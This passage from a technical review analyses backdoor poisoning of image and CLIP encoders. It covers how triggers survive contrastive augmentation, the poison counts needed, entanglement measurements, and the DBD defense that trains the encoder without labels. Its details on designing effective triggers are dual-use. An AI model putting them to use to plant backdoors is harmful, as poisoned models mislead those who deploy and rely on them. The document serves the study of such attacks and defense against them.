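An intermediate result is more informative about the encoder itself. Huang and colleagues froze the SimCLR encoder and trained only a head on all the labels, including the false ones, with ordinary cross-entropy. The attack then succeeded 5.2% of the time for BadNets, 9.5% for WaNet and 12.2% for Blended. This classifier labeled only about 82% of clean images correctly, so it would have assigned some images to the target class without any trigger. The BadNets figure may be little more than such errors. The higher rates for WaNet and Blended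 suggest that whole-image triggers leave some trace in the features, as the survival calculation predicts, but one far too weak to restore the attack, which succeeded more than 98% of the time against the undefended network.

Augmentation could still matter in other ways. Colour distortion might teach the encoder to ignore a faint overlay, and random crops that stretch the image slightly might teach it to ignore small changes of shape, including WaNet's warp. In both cases the trigger would remain in the pixels. Huang and colleagues don't vary the augmentation on its own, so these possibilities remain open.

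When the defense's encoder was replaced with one trained with labels and the later stages were left unchanged, the attack succeeded between 98.4% and 100% of the time for all four triggers. The later stages therefore can't account for the protection on their own. The two encoders differ in both labels and augmentation, so this result doesn't show which difference matters.

### Strong augmentation with the labels kept

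In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) kept the labels and changed the augmentation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 4-by-4 patch on images of the target class, then tested it on patched images of another class. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) published an extended version with more runs in *DP-InstaHide*.

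Both papers compare two ways of combining training images. Mixup averages whole images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label between the two classes by area. The table gives the attack success rate when the patch was on every training image of the target class and when it was on 10% of them.

| Training | All patched, 2020 (4 runs) | All patched, 2021 (20 runs) | 10% patched, 2020 | 10% patched, 2021 |
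|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

Strong augmentation can therefore block much of a patch attack even when the network trains on labels. The difference between mixup and CutMix also fits the survival account. When every target-class image carries the patch, mixup leaves a faded copy in every mixture that involves the class, so the patch remains a perfect cue. CutMix often removes the patch, so the network also trains on pieces of the target class without it and has to learn what the class looks like. Clean accuracy rose accordingly, from 85.0% to 94.2% in the 2021 experiments.

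But CutMix also changes the labels. If a small rectangle containing the patch is pasted onto a picture of a horse, the mixed image gets a label that is mostly "horse". This weakens the link between the patch and the target class even when the patch is fully visible, so part of the effect may come from the labels rather than from hiding the trigger. Cutout, which blacks out a random rectangle and leaves the label unchanged, would better isolate the effect of hiding the trigger. Borgnia and colleagues tested Cutout only against an attack without a trigger, in which subtly altered training images make the network misclassify one chosen picture. Cutout lowered that attack's success rate from 90% to 60%.

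The 2021 paper also covers the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. CutMix reduced its success rate from 65% to 15%, and mixup reduced it to 25%. Borgnia and colleagues didn't test Blended or WaNet. CutMix should work less well on those triggers, since any sizeable piece of the image carries some of the pattern. The study measured only success rates, and a lower rate could mean either that the triggered images had moved back among their source classes or that they still formed a group that the head no longer labelled as the target.

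### Contrastive training with labels

Supervised contrastive learning, or SupCon, comes closer to SimCLR with the labels put back. It uses the same kind of augmented views and a similar loss, but it treats all images with the same listed label as partners:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

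Here $P(i)$ is the set of all other views in the batch with the same label as view $i$. With dirty labels, a patched horse has birds and other patched images as its partners.

Wang and colleagues trained their final classifiers with this loss, and in one run a few false labels were enough to plant a backdoor. Filtering with SimCLR features removed all but 32 of their 1,000 patched images, but a SupCon classifier trained on the remaining data still assigned 68.9% of triggered test images to the target class.

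SupCon normally uses augmentations much like SimCLR's. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they followed that practice. If they did, strong augmentation failed to stop a small patch when training used labels, whereas without labels it left nearly all the poisoned images among neighbours whose labels differed from their false label. This is the best evidence here that the missing labels matter more than the augmentation. It is indirect, because Wang and colleagues weren't trying to separate the two effects and didn't examine where the SupCon encoder placed triggered images.

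SupCon might well place triggered images differently than cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy constrains only the class scores, but SupCon acts on the vectors and pulls together images that share a label. In a set with 5,000 clean birds and 1,000 patched images labelled "bird", about five in six of the images sharing a patched image's label would be clean birds. SupCon should therefore draw triggered images in among the clean target class instead of leaving them in a separate cluster. If so, labels would still create the backdoor, but a defender looking for an isolated group of poisoned images might not find one. Li and colleagues also expect SupCon to link a trigger to the class it appears with, and they left a comparison with ordinary contrastive training to later work.

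Completing the comparison would require training without labels or contrastive augmentation. Wang and colleagues came close with a plain autoencoder, but it grouped even clean images too poorly to give a conclusive result.

### Poison spread over many classes

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images come from many classes, and this variety itself affects whether they cluster. An encoder that groups images by content will separate poisoned horses, frogs and trucks. The same encoder would keep the poisoned images together if they were all birds.

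For both their patch and their frequency trigger, Li and colleagues poisoned only target-class images, in the supervised runs as well as the contrastive ones. The triggered images lay apart from the clean target class after supervised training and mixed with it after contrastive training. This difference between the two kinds of training therefore doesn't depend on spreading the poison over many classes, although the scattering of poisoned images across the feature space does.

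Spreading the poison across classes also weakens the link between the trigger and any one class. In the three-feature example, triggered cats and dogs share only the trigger. If only cats carry it, the trigger always appears with the cat feature, and an encoder can treat it as part of what a cat looks like.

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* tests what happens when the poison is spread across classes. The researchers put a trigger on 5% of ImageNet-100, about 6,500 images chosen at random from all classes, and trained MoCo v2 on the dataset. Averaged over five triggers, accuracy on patched images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for an encoder trained on clean data. The researchers believe that the model couldn't tie the trigger strongly to any class because the trigger appeared on so many. The drop of 4.9 points was slightly larger than the 4.5-point drop MoCo v2 showed with a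 tenth as much poison in a single class, although the researchers describe it as much smaller. Per poisoned image, though, the spread-out poison lowered accuracy only about a tenth as much.

The effect also varied widely around the average for the five triggers. One had no effect, while another reduced accuracy on patched images from 46.5% to 30.6%. For that trigger at least, the encoder had evidently learned to respond to the pattern, even without labels and with the poison spread over 100 classes. The paper doesn't report where those patched images lay, so they may have formed a cluster of their own or moved only slightly from their classes.

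In a variant of the experiment with mismatched views, the researchers kept the trigger in one view of each poisoned target-class image and added patched images from random classes with the trigger in both views. Training then rewarded the encoder for learning the trigger, but not for connecting it with the target class. Only 47 patched images were wrongly assigned to that class, no more than without the extra poison. An attacker who can't use labels therefore has to create the connection through the images, by putting the trigger on one class and ensuring it survives augmentation.

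## When contrastive training forms a trigger cluster of its own

Suppose an attacker stamps the patch on a tenth of the bird images in the training set and on no other images, and the victim trains an encoder without labels. If the attack works, the encoder places a patched horse image among the bird images at test time.

### How the trigger becomes part of a class

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* proposes an explanation. Contrastive training pulls two views of each patched bird together. One view may show the bird's head and the other a wing, but the patch looks nearly the same wherever it appears, so detecting it is an easy way to reduce the loss. Because the patch appears only with birds, the encoder also learns it as part of a bird's usual setting, as it might learn branches or sky. When the patch appears on a horse, the encoder responds as if some evidence of a bird were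 present.

The researchers therefore predicted that an encoder that never has to match two views of an image would not form the association, so the Jigsaw and RotNet tasks should resist the attack. As described earlier, both did, but their features were too poor for the result to mean much.

Masked autoencoders are a better test. They don't match views either, yet they reached about 65% clean accuracy with classifiers trained on 1% of the labels, more than any other method. After training on poisoned data, they wrongly assigned an average of 82 of the 5,000 patched validation images to the target class, up from 13 after training on clean data. For BYOL, which does match views, the number rose from 15 to 1,442. However, the researchers fine-tuned the whole masked autoencoder on clean labelled images, which may have erased part of the backdoor. For BYOL, they froze the encoder and trained only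 a linear head.

The averages also combine widely varying results from ten pairs of target class and trigger. For MoCo v2, the number of wrong assignments ranged from 96 for pickup trucks to 1,480 for tabby cats. For MSF, a variant of BYOL that also pulls an image towards its nearest neighbours, the attack on Rottweilers produced no extra wrong assignments, though it lowered accuracy on patched images by 15 points. The attack on ambulances produced 2,520 wrong assignments. Each target class had its own trigger, so the results don't show whether the class or the trigger caused the variation.

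The amount of poison also affects the average. When the researchers patched every training image of the target class, the average for MoCo v2 rose from 461 to 1,683. When they patched only about 65 images, the average was almost the same as for a clean encoder.

In a run on the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, the target was again Rottweilers, but the classes that wrongly received the most patched images also included Dobermans, schipperkes and two other breeds of dog. The encoder seems to have treated the patch as a sign of dogs in general, so it was still grouping images by content, with the patch as part of that content.

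### A trigger that survives augmentation

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li and colleagues designed their frequency trigger to stay visible in both views. It covers the whole image, so almost any crop contains some of it. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the training images carried the trigger. (SimSiam resembles BYOL but does without the slowly updated copy of the network.)

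| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency pattern | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| Patch in a random position | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Patch fixed in one corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

Chance gives about 10% with ten classes, so the corner patch had no effect. This fits the earlier calculation that random crops rarely keep a small corner patch. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the frequency trigger succeeded 42% to 84% of the time and the randomly placed patch at most 6.3%.

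The comparison somewhat favours the frequency trigger, because Li and colleagues made it twice as strong at test time as in training. They report success rates of 36% in one SimCLR experiment and 67% in another when the trigger was equally strong at both stages.

They also offer a simple model of how the trigger and the class become connected. Let $x$ be a clean bird, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the bird with the trigger added. The model assumes that the encoder mixes the two in proportion:

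$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the features. Marking the second view of each item with a plus sign, the similarity between the two views of the triggered bird is

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big].$$

Contrastive training increases the left-hand side. It can do this by turning the trigger's vector towards the bird's, which increases the term in square brackets. If the attacker spreads the trigger over all classes, the same term pulls the trigger's vector towards every class at once, so the vector doesn't turn much towards any one of them.

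A weakness of the model is that it treats all the vectors as having length 1, even though a mixture of two such vectors has length 1 only if they are identical. Assuming that the mixture has length 1 therefore assumes much of the conclusion. If the encoder rescales the mixture to length 1, as cosine similarity does in effect, two identical mixtures have a similarity of 1 whatever the angle between the bird and trigger vectors. The model shows how training could pull these vectors together, but whether it does has to be measured.

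### Counting triggered neighbours

Li and colleagues made that measurement in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, then trained ResNet-18 encoders on each dataset, either with labels or with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo. They chose the number of epochs so that the supervised and contrastive models had similar clean accuracy. With the frequency trigger, the contrastive attacks succeeded 61.5% to 98.3% of the time on the two CIFAR datasets and 42% to 48% of the time on ImageNet-100.

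Their measure is the entanglement ratio. They collect a pool $D$ containing $n$ clean images from each class and $n$ poisoned ones, which they count as an extra class $c^*$. They then take a separate set $D^t$ of $m$ clean images from the target class and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each in the pool, $N_k(f(x))$. For any class $c$, the ratio is the share of those neighbours that belong to $c$:

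$$\mathrm{ER}(f,c) = \frac{1}{mk} \sum_{x \in D^t}\, \sum_{x' \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,x' \text{ belongs to } c \ \text{ and }\ f(x') \in N_k(f(x))\,\big]$$

For example, two clean birds might have five neighbours each. The first bird's neighbours are two clean birds, two triggered birds and a frog. The second bird's are three clean birds, one triggered bird and a horse. Three of the ten neighbours carry the trigger, so $\mathrm{ER}(f,c^*)$ is 30%, and the ratio for clean birds is 50%.

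Triggered images were much more common among the neighbours under contrastive training than under supervised training, where they were about as common as images of an unrelated class. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, they made up around 31% of the neighbours, about the same share as clean images of the target class. Random placement would give about 1%, since the pool contains 101 groups of equal size.

The CIFAR-100 result comes from an extreme case, though. One percent of its 50,000 training images is 500, which is every training image of one class. If the attacker poisoned 500 target-class images, the encoder never saw that class without the trigger. The sample sizes Li and colleagues give, $n = 800$ and $m = 1{,}000$, also can't describe distinct CIFAR-100 images, since each class has only 600. CIFAR-10 has neither problem because its classes are ten times as large, so 500 poisoned images are a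 tenth of a class's training images. Triggered images were again more common there than images of unrelated classes.

The pattern also held for a patch trigger, for three other network designs, and in the encoder's earlier layers. With a head attached to an early layer, 64.5% of clean images were classified correctly and the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time. At the last layer, clean accuracy was 83.1% and the attack success rate was 86.4%. The encoder seems to build up its representations of the trigger and the ordinary content together.

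The training losses also support this. Unlike the supervised loss, the contrastive loss fell at about the same pace on poisoned and clean images. Li and colleagues argue that the encoder has to learn both the bird and the trigger from a poisoned image. The bird features connect the image to clean bird images, and the trigger connects it to the other poisoned images.

### What happens when the trigger is too strong

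If both connections are necessary, a very strong trigger should weaken the attack because the encoder would retain too little of the bird. Li and colleagues tested this by increasing the strength of the frequency trigger from 0 to 1,000. The main contrastive experiments in their earlier paper used a strength of 50 in training. They tracked the attack success rate and the mutual information between the features of each image with and without the trigger. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so a low value here means that the encoder retains little of the original image once the trigger is present. They estimated it from distances to nearest neighbours, using 2,000 pairs of images.

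Under supervised training, the success rate rose quickly to about 100% and stayed there, while the mutual information dropped to its minimum. A supervised network can label a patched horse "bird" without retaining any information about the horse. Under all three contrastive methods, the mutual information fell more gradually, and the success rate peaked and then fell sharply. The entanglement ratio rose and fell in much the same way.

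Li and colleagues found the same pattern with patches of different widths:

| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A 20-pixel patch covers about 40% of a CIFAR image, so it hides much of the bird. Cropping and blurring can't easily remove or obscure a patch this large. A success rate near 0% is well below the 10% that random assignment would give, which suggests that the triggered images move together into the regions of other classes. At this strength, contrastive training probably produces an isolated trigger cluster, much like the one in supervised features.

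This failure may depend on the data used to fit the head, so it doesn't prove that a strong trigger is harmless. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues describe fitting the head on clean data, which contains no examples linking the isolated group to the label "bird". If a victim fitted it on the poisoned birds and their labels, the head could learn to label the whole group "bird", including any patched horses that landed there.

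The earlier paper by Li and colleagues has a theorem about the rise and fall. Let $\tilde{x}_*$ be an image from another class with the trigger added, and $x$ a clean image of the target class. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x}_*)\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

The bound follows from the mixing model. Suppose that two views of a clean bird match perfectly, as do two views of the trigger, and that the two views of a triggered bird have a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$. The equation for $f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+)$ then gives

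$$f(x)\cdot f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the encoder spreads images evenly, clean images from different classes have an average similarity of about zero. The trigger is then the only source of similarity between the horse and the bird, and multiplying the last inequality by the trigger's share $\alpha$ gives the theorem.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the guaranteed similarity is 0.04 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. It peaks at 0.55 when $\alpha$ is about 0.78 and falls below zero when $\alpha$ is 0.95. Li and colleagues conclude that the entanglement itself must rise and fall, but a falling lower bound only means that the guarantee gets weaker. The theorem also has the mixing model's problem with vector lengths.

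Their experiment is better evidence. They took 1,000 test images from all classes, added the trigger, and found the 100 clean images nearest to each. As the trigger got stronger, the share of target-class images among these neighbours rose from about 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate began to fall later than this share. A head divides the feature space into broad regions, so triggered images can move some distance from the clean birds and still be on the "bird" side of the boundary.

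### A dense group inside a broader class

In the later study, Li and colleagues also used a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 to measure the average distance between pairs of inputs, treating triggered inputs as an eleventh class. On their normalised scale, the average distance was 0.0 within the triggered group and at least 0.56 within each clean class. The 0.0 presumably marks the smallest average on the scale rather than identical vectors. Triggered inputs are therefore packed far more tightly than any clean class, which seems to conflict with the entanglement ratio's suggestion that they are mixed in with clean birds.

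Both can be true because the measurements start from different inputs. The entanglement ratio is based on how many triggered images are near a clean bird image, while the density measurement uses only the distance from a triggered input to other triggered inputs.

A simple geometric example shows how triggered images can form a tight cluster and still have a high entanglement ratio. Suppose the clean birds all lie at distance $R$ from the centre of their region, in random directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so two clean birds are about $1.41R$ apart. A tight group of triggered images at the centre would be only $R$ from each clean bird. The nearest neighbours of every clean bird would then be triggered images, and the entanglement ratio would be 100%, even though the group took up almost no space. A group at distance $d$ from the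 centre would be about $\sqrt{R^2+d^2}$ from a typical clean bird, which is still closer than the other clean birds if $d$ is less than $R$.

Real classes are less regular than this. A compact group of triggered images might lie beside the ducks and far from the ostriches. If three in ten clean birds have only triggered images as neighbours and the other seven have none, the ratio is 30%, the same as if three in ten neighbours of every bird carried the trigger. A ratio of about 31% therefore doesn't show that triggered images are spread throughout the class.

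The t-SNE plots don't settle this either, because t-SNE can make a compact group look as loose as its surroundings.

What the measurements show also depends on which images carry the trigger. For the frequency trigger, Li and colleagues took the poisoned images in the entanglement ratio from the target class. They call the eleventh group in the density measurement "trigger inputs", which could mean triggered birds or triggered images of every class. If it means triggered birds, the two measurements together show only that triggered birds form a tight group among birds.

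Other results suggest that images from other classes join them. The 1,000 triggered images in the earlier paper came from all classes, and at the right strength all their clean neighbours belonged to the target class. That test counted only clean images as neighbours, so it doesn't show how tightly the triggered images cluster with each other.

Li and colleagues also trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 and fitted a head for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With SimCLR, accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones, and the classifier assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class. Li and colleagues suspect that these images cluster near that class. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows a similarly tight group near the target class for face encoders, although there the attacker fine-tunes the encoder directly.

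Together, the results suggest that a successful contrastive attack creates a trigger cluster. Unlike a supervised trigger cluster, it has to lie close enough to clean target-class images for a head to give both the same label.

### Why triggers made for classifiers work poorly

A trigger must survive augmentation and also look different from an augmentation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, tested three nearly invisible triggers designed for supervised classifiers, including WaNet's warp and a photo filter. All three had high success rates under supervised training and lower ones with a self-supervised encoder.

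In their explanation, a perfectly trained contrastive encoder gives every augmented version of an image the same vector. If adding the trigger is one of the augmentations, a triggered horse must have the same vector as any other augmented horse. The encoder can't move it towards the birds without moving all the horses too. Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that no one can plant a backdoor in such an encoder with a trigger from the augmentation set.

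SimCLR's augmentations don't include WaNet's warp, and real encoders aren't perfect. But Zhang and colleagues argue that encoders also learn to ignore changes that merely resemble their augmentations. A classifier using a SimCLR encoder's features performed poorly at separating WaNet images from augmented ones, and a t-SNE plot shows the two groups overlapping. This supports the earlier suggestion that SimCLR may learn to ignore the warp even though cropping rarely removes it.

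The comparison of success rates is less convincing, because Zhang and colleagues used different attacks for the two kinds of training. For supervised training, they poisoned the data. For self-supervised training, they used BadEncoder, in which the attacker retrains a finished encoder to place triggered images near the target class. Some of the difference in success rates could come from the attack method. The same caution applies to their own trigger, which they optimised to differ from the augmentations. It succeeded 99% of the time on average, but the attacker controlled the encoder's training, not just some of its data.

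### Captions in place of labels

Training on images with captions lies between the supervised and self-supervised cases. The best-known method, CLIP, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images from the web. Let $z^x_j$ be the vector for the $j$-th image in a batch of $N$ and $z^t_j$ the vector for its caption. Half of the loss matches images to captions:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_k)/\tau)}$$

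The other half of the loss matches captions to images in the same way. If the captions were ten class names with fixed vectors, those vectors would act as the weights of a classification head, and this half would be close to ordinary cross-entropy. A false caption can therefore do what a false label does. For example, an attacker can put the trigger on images of any kind and give them captions about bananas.

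Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that the text encoder also learns during contrastive training, whereas a label in supervised training is fixed. The model can therefore match a patched image of a horse to a banana caption by moving the caption's vector instead of the image's, but the image encoder is backdoored only if the image's vector moves. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions about the target, because moving all of their vectors is harder than learning one patch.

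One attack poisoned 300 of the 3 million image-caption pairs in the Conceptual Captions dataset (0.01%) with a patch covering less than 1% of each image. When images were classified by comparing their vectors with those of text descriptions of the classes, the attack succeeded about half the time.

They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of ImageNet test images with a wide range of content. It was typically about 0.1 (84 degrees) for clean pairs and 0.78 (39 degrees) when both images carried the patch. This is the most direct measurement of a trigger cluster outside purely supervised training.

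The CLIP attack poisoned a similar number of examples to the attacks on image-only encoders described above, but in a much larger dataset. Its lower poisoning rate, 0.01% compared with 0.5% or 1%, therefore doesn't by itself show that CLIP is easier to poison. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and 0.5% of ImageNet-100 is about 650. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share, at least in this range.

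Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that triggered images form a tight cluster far from clean ones in a t-SNE plot, but have unusually distant neighbours within random batches of 1,024 images. This is because, with only 0.01% of the data poisoned, a triggered image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch, in which case all its neighbours there are distant clean images. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned data, the distance to the 16th-nearest neighbour fell sharply for triggered images and hardly changed for clean ones.

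An attacker can also leave the captions unchanged and add the trigger only to images whose captions already mention the target. *CleanCLIP* (2023) used this attack with 1,500 images whose captions contained the word "banana". The attack is the image-text version of poisoning only the target class, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the target because the two appear together.

Huang and colleagues found that the attack with real captions succeeded 95% of the time on a ResNet-50 image encoder at a poisoning rate of 0.07%. With false captions, a rate of 0.01% was enough for the attack to succeed every time. The researchers suggest that false captions built from a template repeat the same keyword and so act much like a label, whereas real captions about bananas vary.

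The triggered images also stood out slightly less when the captions were unchanged. A triggered image had more distant neighbours than a clean one in 99.8% of comparisons with false captions and 96.8% with unchanged captions. When the image encoder was a vision transformer instead, the figure for unchanged captions was only 69%, but that attack succeeded just 19% of the time, so the encoder may have barely learned the trigger.

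Such a cluster can matter even without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of birthday-cake candles with the same caption in Conceptual Captions, about 0.03% of the data they had. They recovered a trigger pattern for that caption from each of two models, their own and a public one trained on a larger dataset. When the patterns were added to ImageNet test images, the two models chose the birthday-cake caption 92% and 99% of the time.

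## Training the encoder without labels as a defense

Huang and colleagues based a defense on their clustering result, called decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD). The defender has a labelled training set from an untrusted source and full control over the training. Unlike many other defenses, DBD doesn't need a set of images known to be clean. The defender trains an encoder without labels, uses it to decide which labels to trust, and then trains the whole network on those labels.

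### From poisoned data to a finished classifier

The contrastive stage trains an encoder on all the training images without their labels. Huang and colleagues run SimCLR for only 100 epochs because they want features free of the trigger, not the best possible features. If this works, the encoder places each patched horse among clean horses. If the encoder learns the trigger, the later stages start from contaminated features, and DBD has no step that checks for this.

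The defender then freezes the encoder and fits a head to all the listed labels, true and false, for 10 epochs. At this point the head is mainly used to compute a loss for each training image. If the encoder places a patched horse among clean horses, its "bird" label should get a high loss. The defender keeps the labels of the 50% of images with the lowest loss and leaves the other images in the training set without labels.

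Ordinary cross-entropy pushes hardest on the images whose labels look wrong, so the head may end up learning some of the false ones. Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy instead, a loss designed for data with wrong labels. It adds a second cross-entropy term in which the label and the prediction swap places. That term contains the logarithm of zero for every class except the listed one, and the usual remedy is to replace it with a fixed negative number, $-A$. If $p_y$ is the probability of the listed label, the loss becomes

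$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCE}} = -a \log p_y + bA\,(1-p_y),$$

with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$ in DBD. Its slope shows that training pushes the listed label's score up with a strength of

$$(1-p_y)(a + bA\,p_y),$$

compared with $1-p_y$ under ordinary cross-entropy. Take $A = 4$ as an example. A label with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.14 instead of 0.99, while a label with a probability of 50% gets 1.05 instead of 0.5. The head therefore concentrates on labels that already look plausible and leaves the patched horse with a high loss.

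On CIFAR-10, 25,000 images kept their labels. Of the 2,500 poisoned images in each dirty-label attack, 8 kept their false label for BadNets, 6 for Blended and 38 for WaNet. Random selection would have kept about 1,250. Two other losses for noisy labels gave similar final results, so the defense doesn't depend on this particular loss.

When the filter discards the correct labels of clean images that are hard to classify, the model loses some accuracy. Keeping the labels of poisoned images is much more dangerous. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 images are poisoned and the head has learned the trigger. The poisoned images may then have some of the lowest losses, and all 5,000 could be among the 25,000 that keep their labels. Their share of the labelled data would double from 10% to 20%.

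For the last stage, the defender unfreezes the encoder and trains the whole network for another 190 epochs with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, which means that it learns from labelled and unlabelled images together. MixMatch gives each unlabelled image a guessed label based on the network's own predictions, then blends images and labels with mixup. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}'|}\sum_{(x,q)\in\mathcal{X}'} H(p_x, q) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K|\mathcal{U}'|}\sum_{(u,\bar q)\in\mathcal{U}'} \|p_u - \bar q\|_2^2 .$$

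Here $\mathcal{X}'$ and $\mathcal{U}'$ are the blended labelled and unlabelled images, $p$ is the network's prediction, $q$ is a listed label, $\bar q$ is a guessed label, and $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is cross-entropy. The weight $\lambda$ is 15 on CIFAR-10.

If the network guesses "horse" for the patched horses that lost their labels, this stage trains it on patched images with nearly correct labels, which should teach it to ignore the patch. But this stage also trains the encoder with labels, which can build the trigger into its features, and only the choice of labels prevents this.

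DBD also repeats the filtering after every epoch, using the current network's losses. This could create a feedback loop in which the network starts to learn the trigger, the losses of poisoned images fall, more of those images get their false labels back, and the network learns the trigger faster. Huang and colleagues report no such loop, but it would fit the all-or-nothing results that other groups later obtained.

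DBD's main setting is the share of labels to keep. Huang and colleagues found that clean accuracy stayed fairly high even when they kept only 30%, and that the attack success rate stayed near zero at every rate they tried. They warn that a very high rate would let poisoned images back in and recreate the backdoor. If 5% of the data is poisoned, a defender who keeps more than 95% of the labels will keep some false ones even if the ranking is perfect, and if 20% is poisoned, the limit is 80%. The defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, but keeping 50% leaves a wide margin. Keeping fewer labels doesn't protect the model, though, if the poisoned images have the lowest losses.

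### Results against the original attacks

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 and on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 for both. The table gives the attack success rate and clean accuracy with no defense and with DBD.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DBD | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 0.96% | 94.92% | 92.41% |
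| CIFAR-10, Blended | 98.25% | 1.73% | 94.14% | 92.18% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 98.64% | 0.39% | 94.29% | 91.20% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent ($\varepsilon = 16$) | 99.33% | 0.01% | 94.90% | 89.67% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 90.49% | 0.26% | 80.23% | 80.99% |
| ImageNet subset, Blended | 95.57% | 0.16% | 82.07% | 81.63% |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 96.22% | 0.33% | 80.98% | 82.05% |

Huang and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls by less than 2 points for dirty-label attacks. But their CIFAR-10 results show a loss of 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet, and the loss for the label-consistent attack was 5.2 points. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy hardly changed.

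The closest competing defenses needed clean samples amounting to 5% of the training data. One of them, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate to 2.33% for BadNets but left it at 98.52% for WaNet. DBD also prevented the backdoor when 20% of the training images were poisoned, and when the attacker drew a different trigger for each image from a range of patterns.

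The defense also stops the attacks when MoCo v2 or BYOL replaces SimCLR, and clean accuracy changes little. Across the four attacks, clean accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 92.4% with SimCLR, from 91.5% to 93.0% with MoCo v2, and from 90.1% to 92.0% with BYOL.

### Locating the backdoor

Huang and colleagues replaced or removed parts of DBD to find out which stage provides the protection. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy.

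| Version | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised encoder, later stages unchanged | 100% / 93.66% | 99.93% / 93.47% | 98.40% / 81.91% |
| SimCLR encoder, head with cross-entropy | 5.20% / 82.25% | 12.19% / 81.85% | 9.48% / 80.29% |
| SimCLR encoder, head with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.12% / 82.34% | 6.24% / 82.30% | 7.08% / 81.15% |
| The same, with the head then refitted on the kept labels | 4.02% / 78.94% | 3.70% / 78.78% | 5.87% / 78.51% |
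| Full DBD | 0.96% / 92.41% | 1.73% / 92.18% | 0.39% / 91.20% |

With a supervised encoder, the later stages do nothing to stop the attack, probably because the encoder's features already make the false labels easy to fit. The head can easily label a horse image with the trigger patch "bird", so the image gets a low loss and the filter keeps it. For this encoder, at least, the backdoor is in the features before the defender fits a new head.

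With a SimCLR encoder, the attack rarely succeeds, even when a plain head is trained on data that includes every false label. Some of the remaining successes are ordinary classification errors. If the model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would send about 2% of images from other classes to the target class.

The later stages mostly recover clean accuracy. Refitting the head on the kept labels lowers the attack success rate further, but it also lowers accuracy by about 3 points because half of the images no longer contribute. MixMatch then raises accuracy by about 13 points. Part of this gain must come from adjusting the encoder to the classes and part from using the unlabelled images, but separating the two would require another run that trains the whole network on the kept half alone.

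### What the defense costs to run

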